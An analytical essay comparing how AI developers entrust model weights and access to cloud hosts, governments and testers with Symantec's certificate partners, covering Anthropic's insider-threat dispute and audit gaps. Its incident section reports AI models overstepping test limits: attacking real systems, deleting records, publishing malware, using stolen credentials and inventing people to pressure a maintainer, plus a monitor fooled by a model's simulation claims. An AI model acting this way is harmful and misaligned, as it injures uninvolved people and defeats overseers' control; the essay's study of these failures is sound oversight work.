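Some government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), want to examine models before public release. They can test a model without holding its weights, since a developer can give testers a private login to a version with fewer safeguards or let them work on its machines.

A US executive order of June 2026 created a new kind of early access, which RUSI describes as a voluntary preview for the US government before any other trusted partner sees the model. A classified threshold determines which models it covers. There is no "public account of what that access actually involves", so outsiders cannot tell whether the government gets a login, visits the developer or receives a copy of the weights.

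The preview may also be less voluntary than it sounds. RUSI's commentary notes that a developer may offer early access to win government contracts, and that the June order to suspend Fable 5 showed the government could order what it had so far only requested. A developer in that position would find it awkward to demand inspections of the government's computers.

The EU sets out its powers more openly, in published articles of the AI Act. These allow its AI Office to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. But the accompanying code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it. According to RUSI, developers are also reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is their regulator.

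The table sets out the arrangements as the companies, courts and commentators describe them. "Not stated" means that these accounts leave the point open.

| Arrangement | Who has custody of the weights | Who can run the model | Who can change the model or its safeguards | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Customers who meet AWS's conditions | Anthropic trains new versions; AWS helped improve Fable 5's safeguards; whether AWS can switch them off alone is not stated | Prompts and outputs for up to 30 days where customers must agree to sharing; otherwise little or nothing |
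| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's customers, who log in through AWS | Anthropic | Prompts and outputs |
| Claude in Foundry, Azure version | Unclear: Microsoft's hardware, Anthropic's operation | Foundry customers | Anthropic; Microsoft's powers are not stated | Prompts and outputs, with human review of flagged material |
| Claude in Foundry, Anthropic version | Anthropic | Foundry customers | Anthropic | Prompts and outputs |
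| OpenAI's models under Microsoft's licence | Not stated | Microsoft and its customers | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Daybreak models in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Eligible customers and AWS's security teams | Not stated | No access to the account where the models run; any sharing of prompts is not stated |
| Claude Gov in Pentagon networks, before removal | The department, its contractors or their cloud providers | The department and its contractors | Anthropic can only supply a replacement, which the department and cloud providers test first | No prompts and no risk scores |
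| US government preview of new models | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

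## What do developers promise about partners, and who checks?

A developer that puts its weights on another company's machines depends on that company's security. Anthropic's promises about such security are the best documented, because a critic publicly challenged them in late 2025 and two Anthropic employees answered him.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's safety framework until February 2026 was its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under this policy, the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into levels. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, for its new model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make weapons such as biological ones.

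The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on how the company met the standard, reprints the details. Anthropic had to keep out attackers including criminals, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams" and its own employees. It did not have to guard against states that targeted it specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated" insiders, those who had or could request access to "systems that process model weights". Where a partner ran a model, Anthropic had to document how the model would still meet the standard.

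The exception for insiders had only just become this wide. Before 14 May 2025, according to Anthropic's history of the policy, it explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic explained the change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It reasoned that a weapons disaster would probably require many people to have an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk.

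### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, thought Anthropic was probably breaking its promise. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), he argued that the companies hosting Claude could steal it. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions and Microsoft had just begun to offer it, so he inferred that the weights were in many ordinary data centres.

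If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The team could alter the access logs, or divert network traffic to a different machine while setting up a new copy of the model. It is extremely difficult to stop someone with that much access from reading a machine's memory. Anthropic had helped to describe protections that would make such a theft harder, but Habryka believed that most were not yet standard in data centres.

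He did not think either exception covered this kind of theft. It would not need a state's backing or a newly discovered software flaw, so the exception for about ten exceptionally capable groups did not seem to apply. The exception for insiders did not apply either, because everyone he had asked understood "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic.

Habryka was concerned with whether the policy meant anything, and he did not accuse Anthropic of recklessness. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year, and he had long thought Anthropic's security commitments "unrealistically aggressive".

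The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied on Twitter that Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain from theft. That is a good reason to expect no theft, but it does not show that Anthropic kept its promise. The promise was about how well Anthropic could resist certain attackers, and it made no exception for those with little motive. Mozilla had rejected a similar defence from Symantec, insisting on judging certificate authorities by capability.

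Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and that "cloud environments are no different". He would not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that no cloud provider could extract the weights even with an executive's help. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered by email that the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

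Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, wrote that the threat was "out of scope for our RSP". He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners or that their executives would approve a theft. He also cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which he thought supported his broader reading of "insider".

These replies are compatible. Clinton's means that Anthropic did not lower its standard for cloud providers, and Karnofsky's means that the standard never covered those providers' executives. Someone who had read only Clinton's public reply could easily have concluded that the weights were safe from the companies hosting them.

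### How many people the promise left out

Habryka estimated that his own reading of "sophisticated insider" excluded 50 to 100 people from the promise, and that Karnofsky's excluded 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky disputed the larger number. He expected Anthropic's own people to outnumber outsiders in the excluded group, and did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

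This exposed a further disagreement, over who counts as a sophisticated insider. Karnofsky had assumed the term meant someone with permission to access the weights themselves, but the policy referred to access to the systems that process them, and he could not find out why. The difference matters in a data centre, where a manager may be able to walk up to a server or log in to it without permission to open the files it holds.

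Karnofsky then said that he counted such people among the attackers Anthropic had to resist. This made the exception much smaller, but it also raised Habryka's question again, since Anthropic would have to stop a data-centre manager from taking a copy. Karnofsky's impression was that it could, but he added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

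| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | People excluded from the promise | Whom Anthropic must still stop at a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| People at Anthropic with access to the systems (Habryka's reading) | 50 to 100, by Habryka's estimate | Everyone, including executives |
| People at Anthropic or its partners with access to the systems (Habryka's first understanding of Karnofsky's reading) | 2,000 to 3,000, by Habryka's estimate | Only those without access to the systems |
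| People at Anthropic or its partners with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky's later explanation) | Unknown; Habryka guessed hundreds, or perhaps only tens | Anyone who can reach the machines but lacks authorised access to the weights |

Habryka had the better case on the wording. The policy defined the two kinds of insider in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic also referred to employees when it explained the change. That explanation relied on the group being small, so it gives little support for an exception that covers thousands of people at companies Anthropic does not run.

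Karnofsky's argument about the danger was stronger. He was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and keeping out opportunistic thieves would provide most of the protection against them. An Amazon executive is unlikely to supply anyone with biological weapons. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own AI models, so they have a commercial motive that most of Anthropic's suppliers lack.

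A one-sentence definition of "insider" would have settled the argument about wording. Checking whether Anthropic had kept its promise would require knowing who at each cloud provider could log in to the machines or physically reach them, and whether the hardware kept the weights encrypted while the model was running. The best evidence would be a test in which people with a data-centre manager's access tried to copy the weights. Anthropic had a duty to document its partners' environments, which should have produced at least some of this information. Clinton's refusal to discuss partners is understandable, since details could help an attacker, but it left the public with only his word.

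### What the partners had to do

About six months before the dispute, Anthropic described its partners' duties in a single table cell of the ASL-3 report. Third-party partners "must implement equivalent security controls", and the report lists nine, including multi-factor authentication, audit logging, penetration testing (hiring people to attack a system and find its weaknesses), protection against insider threats, and controls on who approves access for model deployments.

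One of Anthropic's main controls, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, shows why "equivalent" protection is hard to achieve on someone else's premises. Because weights are large, the limit slows theft and gives defenders time to notice it. For example, a 2-terabyte file would take less than half an hour to copy at 10 gigabits per second but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. The limit helps against a hacker who has to send the file over the network, but not against a person who copies it inside the building and carries it out.

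Under the other control, an Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. The procedure prevents a dishonest employee from acting alone. If a cloud provider used the same procedure, it would employ both the person asking and the person approving, so the procedure would offer much less protection against an order from the provider's executives.

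Anthropic's report includes attacks on "cloud infrastructure providers" among the supply-chain threats to its weights. In that scenario, an outside attacker compromises the provider. None of the six routes of attack the report describes covers Habryka's scenario, in which the provider itself steals the weights.

### The policy since February 2026

Karnofsky had promised to argue for a clarification in the next version of the policy. Habryka suggested that Anthropic make an explicit exception for the big cloud providers, replace the word "insider", or at least define it.

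Anthropic did none of these. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and removed the disputed passage. The version in force since 8 July, which Anthropic's policy page still listed as current on 2 December 2026, does not list the attackers the company must keep out and has no clause on third-party environments. Anthropic said that lists of required controls had proved too rigid, and that it preferred to specify what a developer should be able to argue about its safety.

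Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, though the specifics may change as long as the measures stay at least as robust. These protections presumably include the controls it required of partners in 2025. But to show that Anthropic had broken its promise, a critic would now have to show that its protections as a whole had become weaker, which is much harder than pointing to an attacker on a list.

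Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy, reviews "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with the policy. This gives someone at the company a reason to object before Anthropic signs a bad deal. The policy does not specify what such a contract must contain.

The new version also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit unconditionally to the second. Some of the recommendations for the industry would considerably change cloud providers' position. For example, once AI can do the work of a developer's research staff, the developer should be able to argue that even "malicious employees and other insiders" with the greatest access could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. ASL-3 had excluded people with that kind of access.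 "Other insiders" implies that some insiders are not employees, although the measures that follow mention only "employees and contractors".

Anthropic makes an exception to this stricter standard for companies bound by a credible safety regime that covers the whole industry. Those companies would not have to treat one another as "threats to each other's model weights". Amazon, Google and Microsoft could all fall under such a regime as AI developers. Anthropic would then have the explicit exception that Habryka suggested, but with a condition he did not attach. The condition makes sense, provided somebody enforces the regime inside the companies' data centres.

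### Stricter rules for testers than for hosts

Anthropic has published far more detailed rules for some partners that do not hold its weights. After several security incidents during tests in the summer of 2026, it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these practices.

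By default, a tester must run cybersecurity tests in an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model's API. The tester must verify this arrangement before every evaluation. Before that, the model should try to escape under close human supervision, so that people can find any gaps. Every prompt must state what the model may and may not touch, and a monitor must end the exercise if the model exceeds those limits.

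These testers can only query the model, so they could misuse it or lose control of what it does, but they have no weights to copy. The rules are specific because Anthropic knew exactly what had gone wrong in the tests. Under these rules, the testers do the checking. Anthropic has resumed outside cyber tests on these terms and was developing similar practices for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, which also runs without the cyber safeguards.

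According to the same post, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Both changes make theft harder at Anthropic. The first would also reduce the number of sophisticated insiders, at least among its own staff, though Anthropic does not give the number before or after.

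### Who checks

The table lists each of Anthropic's promises and the check on it. "Not stated" means that Anthropic's account of the promise does not cover that point.

| Promise | Who checks | Does the check reach the partner's premises? | What Anthropic publishes about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners have security controls equivalent to Anthropic's (2025) | Not stated | Not stated | The kinds of control |
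| Anthropic's own security meets recognised standards | Outside auditors and penetration testers | Not stated | The names of its certifications and a general account of the audits |
| ASL-3 protections will stay at least as strong (2026) | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report; outsiders review it in some circumstances | Not required | A redacted Risk Report every three to six months |
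| Major partnership contracts fit the policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Not required | Not stated |
| Anthropic follows the policy's main procedures | An outside reviewer, about once a year | Not required | Not stated |
| Testers isolate models that have reduced cyber safeguards | The testers | Yes, but the testers inspect themselves | The practices they must follow |

Outsiders have audited Anthropic's security. The 2025 report names four certifications or attestations that required an audit, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Auditors also examined an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, which is some evidence that their review was substantive. But the report does not give the auditors' findings. Its section on audits does not mention partners' sites, and the simulated attacks described in the report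 were on Anthropic.

A cloud provider may well have its own audits, and Anthropic may read them. A developer that relied on those audits would be in much the same position as Symantec, which relied on its RAs' WebTrust reports. Even if the audits were good, someone at the developer would have to check that they covered the right machines.

The Risk Reports Anthropic introduced in 2026 are more informative than a certificate. Each must describe the security measures in place and discuss how effective they are. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on model weight security. However, the current policy allows the company to withhold sensitive details about "organizations with whom we work" and anything a contract requires it to keep confidential. Information about a cloud provider's security could easily fall into both categories.

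An outside reviewer would see more, because Anthropic may withhold material from reviewers only if sharing it would break the law or make the company lose a legal right. But Anthropic has to arrange a full outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request a review.

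Even then, the reviewer assesses the report's reasoning and evidence. Anthropic must choose reviewers who are experts in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, but the policy does not require them to visit a data centre or know how to inspect one. The yearly outside review is narrower, because it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It could confirm that the Responsible Scaling Officer had reviewed a hosting contract without checking whether the host followed it.

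Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic has also worked with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to have the same kind of access as an employee. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), presents them as the first step in a plan for the whole industry. They should learn much more than someone who only reads a report, and an evaluator could ask to see what Anthropic knows about its partners. But Anthropic's employees cannot access the machines that run Claude in Amazon Bedrock, so an evaluator with the same access could not inspect them unless Amazon agreed.

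Other developers have made promises about audits too. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei is more positive and writes that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can invite outsiders in and still decide what to do about their findings.

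### What the law adds

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes developers' voluntary safety frameworks as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act.

California's law on safety frameworks, SB 53, covers the protection of unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. If customers can use a model only through a cloud, its weights are still unreleased in the ordinary sense, so the duty to protect them should still apply on the cloud provider's machines. But the developer authorises the transfer to that provider, so the duty does not by itself determine which hosts a developer may choose or how closely it must supervise them.

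Habryka's dispute arose shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A similar argument about the word "insider" could now matter in court if the word appeared in a framework covered by the law. The Responsible Scaling Policy may not be the right document for that case, because Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. The removal of the clause on third-party environments from that voluntary policy therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic has dropped the duty everywhere.

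In the EU, the AI Office could demand a developer's hosting contracts and any security reports its cloud providers had given it. The AI Office would then know more about a host than the public does, but it would not have inspected the host, and the developer might have no right to arrange an inspection. The "appropriate access" that the EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators may not help either, because an evaluator can test a model thoroughly through an API without learning who could copy its weights.

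Amodei wants legislation to go further, and in November 2026 he proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI, including requirements for testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. The value of such a law for weights on a partner's machines would depend heavily on whether auditors could examine the partner as well as the developer.

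## Have partners of AI developers already failed?

Outsiders trusted with AI models have been involved in at least six known failures since 2022. In four, the trouble came from how people, or the model itself, used the access they had, and nobody is known to have taken any weights. In the other two, somebody copied the weights and put them on the internet.

### Mythos Preview and the vendor

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models. At least one of Anthropic's suppliers could also reach the model. In its statement, Anthropic mentioned only "one of our third-party vendor environments", without saying what work the vendor did or how much access it needed.

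Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and used it regularly from then on. One of them worked for Anthropic as a contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The intruders therefore relied on access through one outside company and a leak from another.

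The public learned of this because a source told a Bloomberg reporter and supplied documents. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions screenshots and a live demonstration. When Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, the group had been using the model for up to three weeks and reportedly still had access.

Anthropic said it was investigating. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of activity beyond the vendor's environment. Anthropic does not seem to have published a conclusion, so it is hard to judge whether the vendor broke Anthropic's rules or the rules were too loose.

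The group could query the model but had no copy of the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking, which was lucky because hacking was the reason for restricting the model. But there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic or the vendor had noticed the group's requests before Bloomberg reported them.

### Test environments with an open connection

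Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs cybersecurity tests in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. An outside company built some of these tests. As is usual for such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards used in the public versions.

The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. In four cases, a mistake in the company's setup had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a real company of a similar name, downloaded that company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

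Anthropic looked for such cases only after a competitor had found some. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model wrote and did, and announced three cases on 30 July. The search had missed a batch of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The fourth case dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

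Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It notified the affected organisations and paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. It also signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks.

The outside company made the original mistake, but Anthropic had depended on it not to make one. Anthropic admitted "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It had watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first three cases involved six runs, so a random tenth of the 141,000 transcripts would have had about an even chance of missing all six (0.9^6 is 0.53). A reviewer who drew one of the six would still have had to recognise that the targets were real.

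### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what the most capable models could do if misused. Developers let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and in July 2026 it did so for a hacking challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models.

In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions against people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

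AISI's own security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, three days after the first unauthorised action. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI alerted GitHub, which hosted the project, and published its report on 4 August.

By its own account, AISI had set nearly all of the conditions that made this possible:

- It deliberately connected the test to the internet so that the models could download tools.
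- It did not tell the models to leave real systems and people alone.
- In some runs, an error in its prompt led the model to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended limits.
- It had no monitor watching the runs as they happened.

AISI said it had accepted the risk of an open internet connection for earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same account of the main conditions. Internet access was intentional and was AISI's standard practice at the time, but no longer is.

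Anthropic shares some of the responsibility, because AISI needed its permission to run Mythos 5 without filters. Anthropic drew up its current conditions for outside testers only after the incident. AISI also described its settings as common practice in the field, so it probably did not break any rule Anthropic had given it. Anthropic did not publicly blame AISI. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company called for "a broader conversation" about how to test such models safely.

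*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clearer instructions would have been enough to prevent the attack by replaying the episode in a simulation. A model on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked every time. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 runs out of 25.

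An explicit prohibition would therefore probably have prevented most such attacks, but not all, and it might work better in the original prompt than in a summary. A closed network would have kept the model from reaching the maintainer whatever it tried to do. AISI (2026) took the same view in October, writing that test environments must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

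The two organisations investigated the incident together, and a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. Anthropic did not give AISI the next model in the series, Mythos 5.1, to test before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. It is unclear whether this was a response to the incident. AISI eventually got to use the model, since Järviniemi and colleagues included it in their experiments.

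### Microsoft's early test of GPT-4

Microsoft could build OpenAI's models into its own products and run them on its own cloud, which is far more access than a tester has. In return, a joint safety board of the two companies was meant to approve important releases in advance.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with the unreleased GPT-4 on users in India in late 2022 without the board's required approval. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it. Kokotajlo said that the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that it did not stop the wider launch that followed. The public learned of the test about a year and a half after it took place.

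Microsoft was entitled to have GPT-4 but used it without a required permission. There was no break-in or theft of weights. The companies had agreed to require the board's approval, but Microsoft's computers could run GPT-4 without that approval, much as CrossCert's staff could clear Symantec's flags without asking Symantec.

### Two leaks of weights

Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, an anonymous user of a public forum posted a link to download them. Meta didn't need monitoring to learn of the leak, because the link was public. It asked websites to remove copies but could not retrieve those already downloaded, and it kept giving the weights to approved researchers. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, so it isn't certain that an approved researcher was at fault. Someone could have taken the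 files from one, for example. That July, Meta made the next version available to almost everyone.

A model from the French developer Mistral leaked through a customer. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a set of weights to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and other users noticed that the model's answers closely resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a company with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. He said the copy carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace it. Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, but did not demand that the site take the file down.

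Neither company had much need for secrecy, since Meta had already given LLaMA's weights to many people it barely knew and Mistral published the weights of several of its models. We therefore can't infer much from either leak about how well a partner would guard a model that the developer was determined to keep secret. The leaks do confirm that one person with a copy is enough to make a model's weights public.

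### Who noticed

No developer's monitoring caught any of these six failures in progress. Anthropic's transcript search comes closest, but OpenAI's disclosure prompted it, and the intrusions were over by then. A journalist's source exposed the Mythos Preview group, and members of the public found the leaked weights, just as an outsider had found CrossCert's certificates in public logs. Only AISI's monitoring caught a problem in progress, and that was partly luck, because the system checked for unusual network traffic and had no information about what the model was doing.

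Anthropic has since tested its newer monitors on the old transcripts. Those that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the behaviour as harming nobody. Live monitors also work only where they are installed, and installing them on a partner's machines requires the partner's agreement.

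Six cases are too few to establish how often partners fail, because partners that have had access to models without incident do not make the news, and nobody outside the companies knows how many there are. Anthropic's involvement in three of the six does not show that it chooses partners badly, because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for its own failures and published what it found. A developer that had not searched would have fewer known failures.

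The set is also skewed towards failures that were bound to attract attention, such as a public download link or an attack on a stranger's software. A cloud engineer who copied a model's weights and kept quiet would have produced no strange behaviour, transcript or forum post, so the lack of such a case on record is only weak evidence that it has never happened. The cases are better evidence that a good reputation doesn't prevent mistakes. Microsoft and a government institute set up to study AI risks are about as respectable as partners get, and both did things with a model that its developer had not intended.

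## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it break?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between Symantec's partners and the organisations that hold a developer's model weights. Two 2026 papers on AI draw on the certificate system's public logs, but neither is about delegation. *Right to History* adapts the logs to record what AI agents do on a computer, and *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* cites them as a forerunner of its method for preserving evidence of an AI system's policy decisions.

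*Frontier AI Auditing* looks for lessons in six other fields, from food safety to finance, but not in certificates. Its closest case to Symantec's is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from managers. But Boeing was checking its own product, so the case is a better warning about developers that assess themselves than about partners that look after a developer's property. Symantec's record fits those partners better, though matching them to its grades rests on argument, since no literature covers it.

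### Which partner resembles which?

The table compares what each side can do when a relationship goes wrong.

| AI arrangement | Nearest Symantec partner | How Symantec could stop the partner | How the developer can stop the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company using Mythos on Anthropic's machines | RA, such as CrossCert | Switch off its issuing rights | Close its account |
| AWS running Claude in Bedrock | GeoRoot company, such as UniCredit | Revoke the partner's CA certificate | Ask AWS to stop and to delete the weights |
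| The Pentagon running Claude Gov | US Federal Bridge | Revoke its signature or let it expire | Ask, and supply no newer version |
| An outside evaluator | None | Not applicable | End its access, and with it the evaluation |

CrossCert could make Symantec's computers sign a certificate but never had the signing key. A company with approved access to Mythos, Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity model, is in a similar position if the model runs on Anthropic's machines. It can get the model to do a great deal, perhaps with some safeguards switched off, but it has no weights file to copy. The comparison breaks in how the harm occurs. CrossCert's certificates were dangerous because browsers everywhere accepted them on Symantec's authority, whereas a working cyberattack does not depend on anyone's trust.

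AWS resembles a GeoRoot company such as UniCredit. It runs Claude in Bedrock on machines that Anthropic's staff cannot access, and UniCredit ran its CA where Symantec's filters did not apply. But UniCredit signed with its own key, which Symantec could stop supporting without affecting anyone else's certificates. AWS has a copy of Claude itself, so Anthropic has nothing separate to withdraw. The equivalent would have been for Symantec to give a partner a copy of its own signing key, and it did not do that for any partner.

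A newer arrangement falls between the grades. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Claude can now run inside customers' own data centres, in installations called AWS AI Factories. OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). The customer provides the building, power and network connection, and AWS operates the system. The Turkish bank Akbank is an early user. AWS says its hardware prevents both AWS and Anthropic from accessing the customer's data. Anthropic also needs protection from the customer, because the customer controls who enters the building.

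GeoRoot customers also kept their CAs on their own premises, but they ran the CAs themselves. An AI Factory has more in common with two CAs that Symantec ran solely for the Japanese phone company NTT DoCoMo. Mozilla records that Symantec classed these two with GeoRoot and so left them off the list of CAs in its own audits, as it did with CAs that customers operated. Symantec's staff did all the identity checks with audited software, but no audit covered the underlying infrastructure until the one for 2015–16. An AI Factory involves three companies, one more than the DoCoMo arrangement, and each could easily assume that another is checking who can reach the weights.

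Claude Gov resembles the Federal Bridge because in both cases a company's name was attached to a government system it could not inspect. Symantec seems not to have realised what effect its signature would have in browsers, while Anthropic knew what it was providing and negotiated terms. But Symantec could withdraw more easily, by letting its signature expire. The comparison does not cover every government customer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, used the commercial version of Claude and was much more like an ordinary user.

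Evaluators don't fit any of the grades, because Symantec's partners helped it sell or issue certificates, while an evaluator's job is to find fault with the developer. Their closest counterpart is KPMG, Symantec's auditor. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* found that evaluators mostly had API access, and even that was at the developer's discretion. The danger with an evaluator is that it will not look hard enough at the developer, whereas with an RA it was that Symantec would not look hard enough at its partner. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

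An evaluator can still do damage with its access, as the UK institute's test of Mythos 5 showed in July 2026, so some restrictions that suit an RA suit an evaluator too. But a developer could use such restrictions to keep out an evaluator it finds inconvenient.

### What the two cases share

The named company gets the blame in both settings. Mozilla held Symantec responsible for what CrossCert did, and in June 2026 the US government addressed its order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Anthropic, although AWS was also running Fable 5 for customers. The law is less clear for AI. The certificate rules hold a CA responsible for delegated work "as if the tasks had not been delegated", wording that Symantec had to respond to in 2017. California's law is less explicit about a developer's responsibility for its hosts.

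*From Chains to Trees*, an essay on website certificates, distinguishes the chain of signatures from the hierarchy of organisations that answer for them, and attributes nearly every interesting failure to mismatches between the two. Similarly, in AI, a map of the machines that hold a model's weights would not match a map of the companies that have promised to protect them.

Outsiders have trouble telling who acted. Nobody could identify CrossCert's certificates from their contents, and nobody can tell from Claude's answers whose machine produced them. The partner may also have the only records. Symantec relied on CrossCert to keep the records of CrossCert's identity checks, and in some places it relied on its registration authorities even to tell customers that it had revoked their certificates. AWS and the Pentagon likewise hold records that Anthropic cannot see. A watermark can help trace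 a leaked copy, as Mistral's may have done, but only if the copy turns up.

The delegating company also has commercial reasons not to scrutinise its partners too closely. Someone on Mozilla's mailing list asked Symantec why it had dismissed employees over bad certificates but still did business with RAs that had done worse and paid it for certificates. Symantec answered "Not applicable", explaining that RAs paid for the products they sold, not for the right to be an RA. It did not address whether that revenue had influenced its decision to keep working with them. When Symantec closed the RA programme, it offered three of the four companies a lesser role as processing agents and was willing to keep all four, including CrossCert, as resellers.

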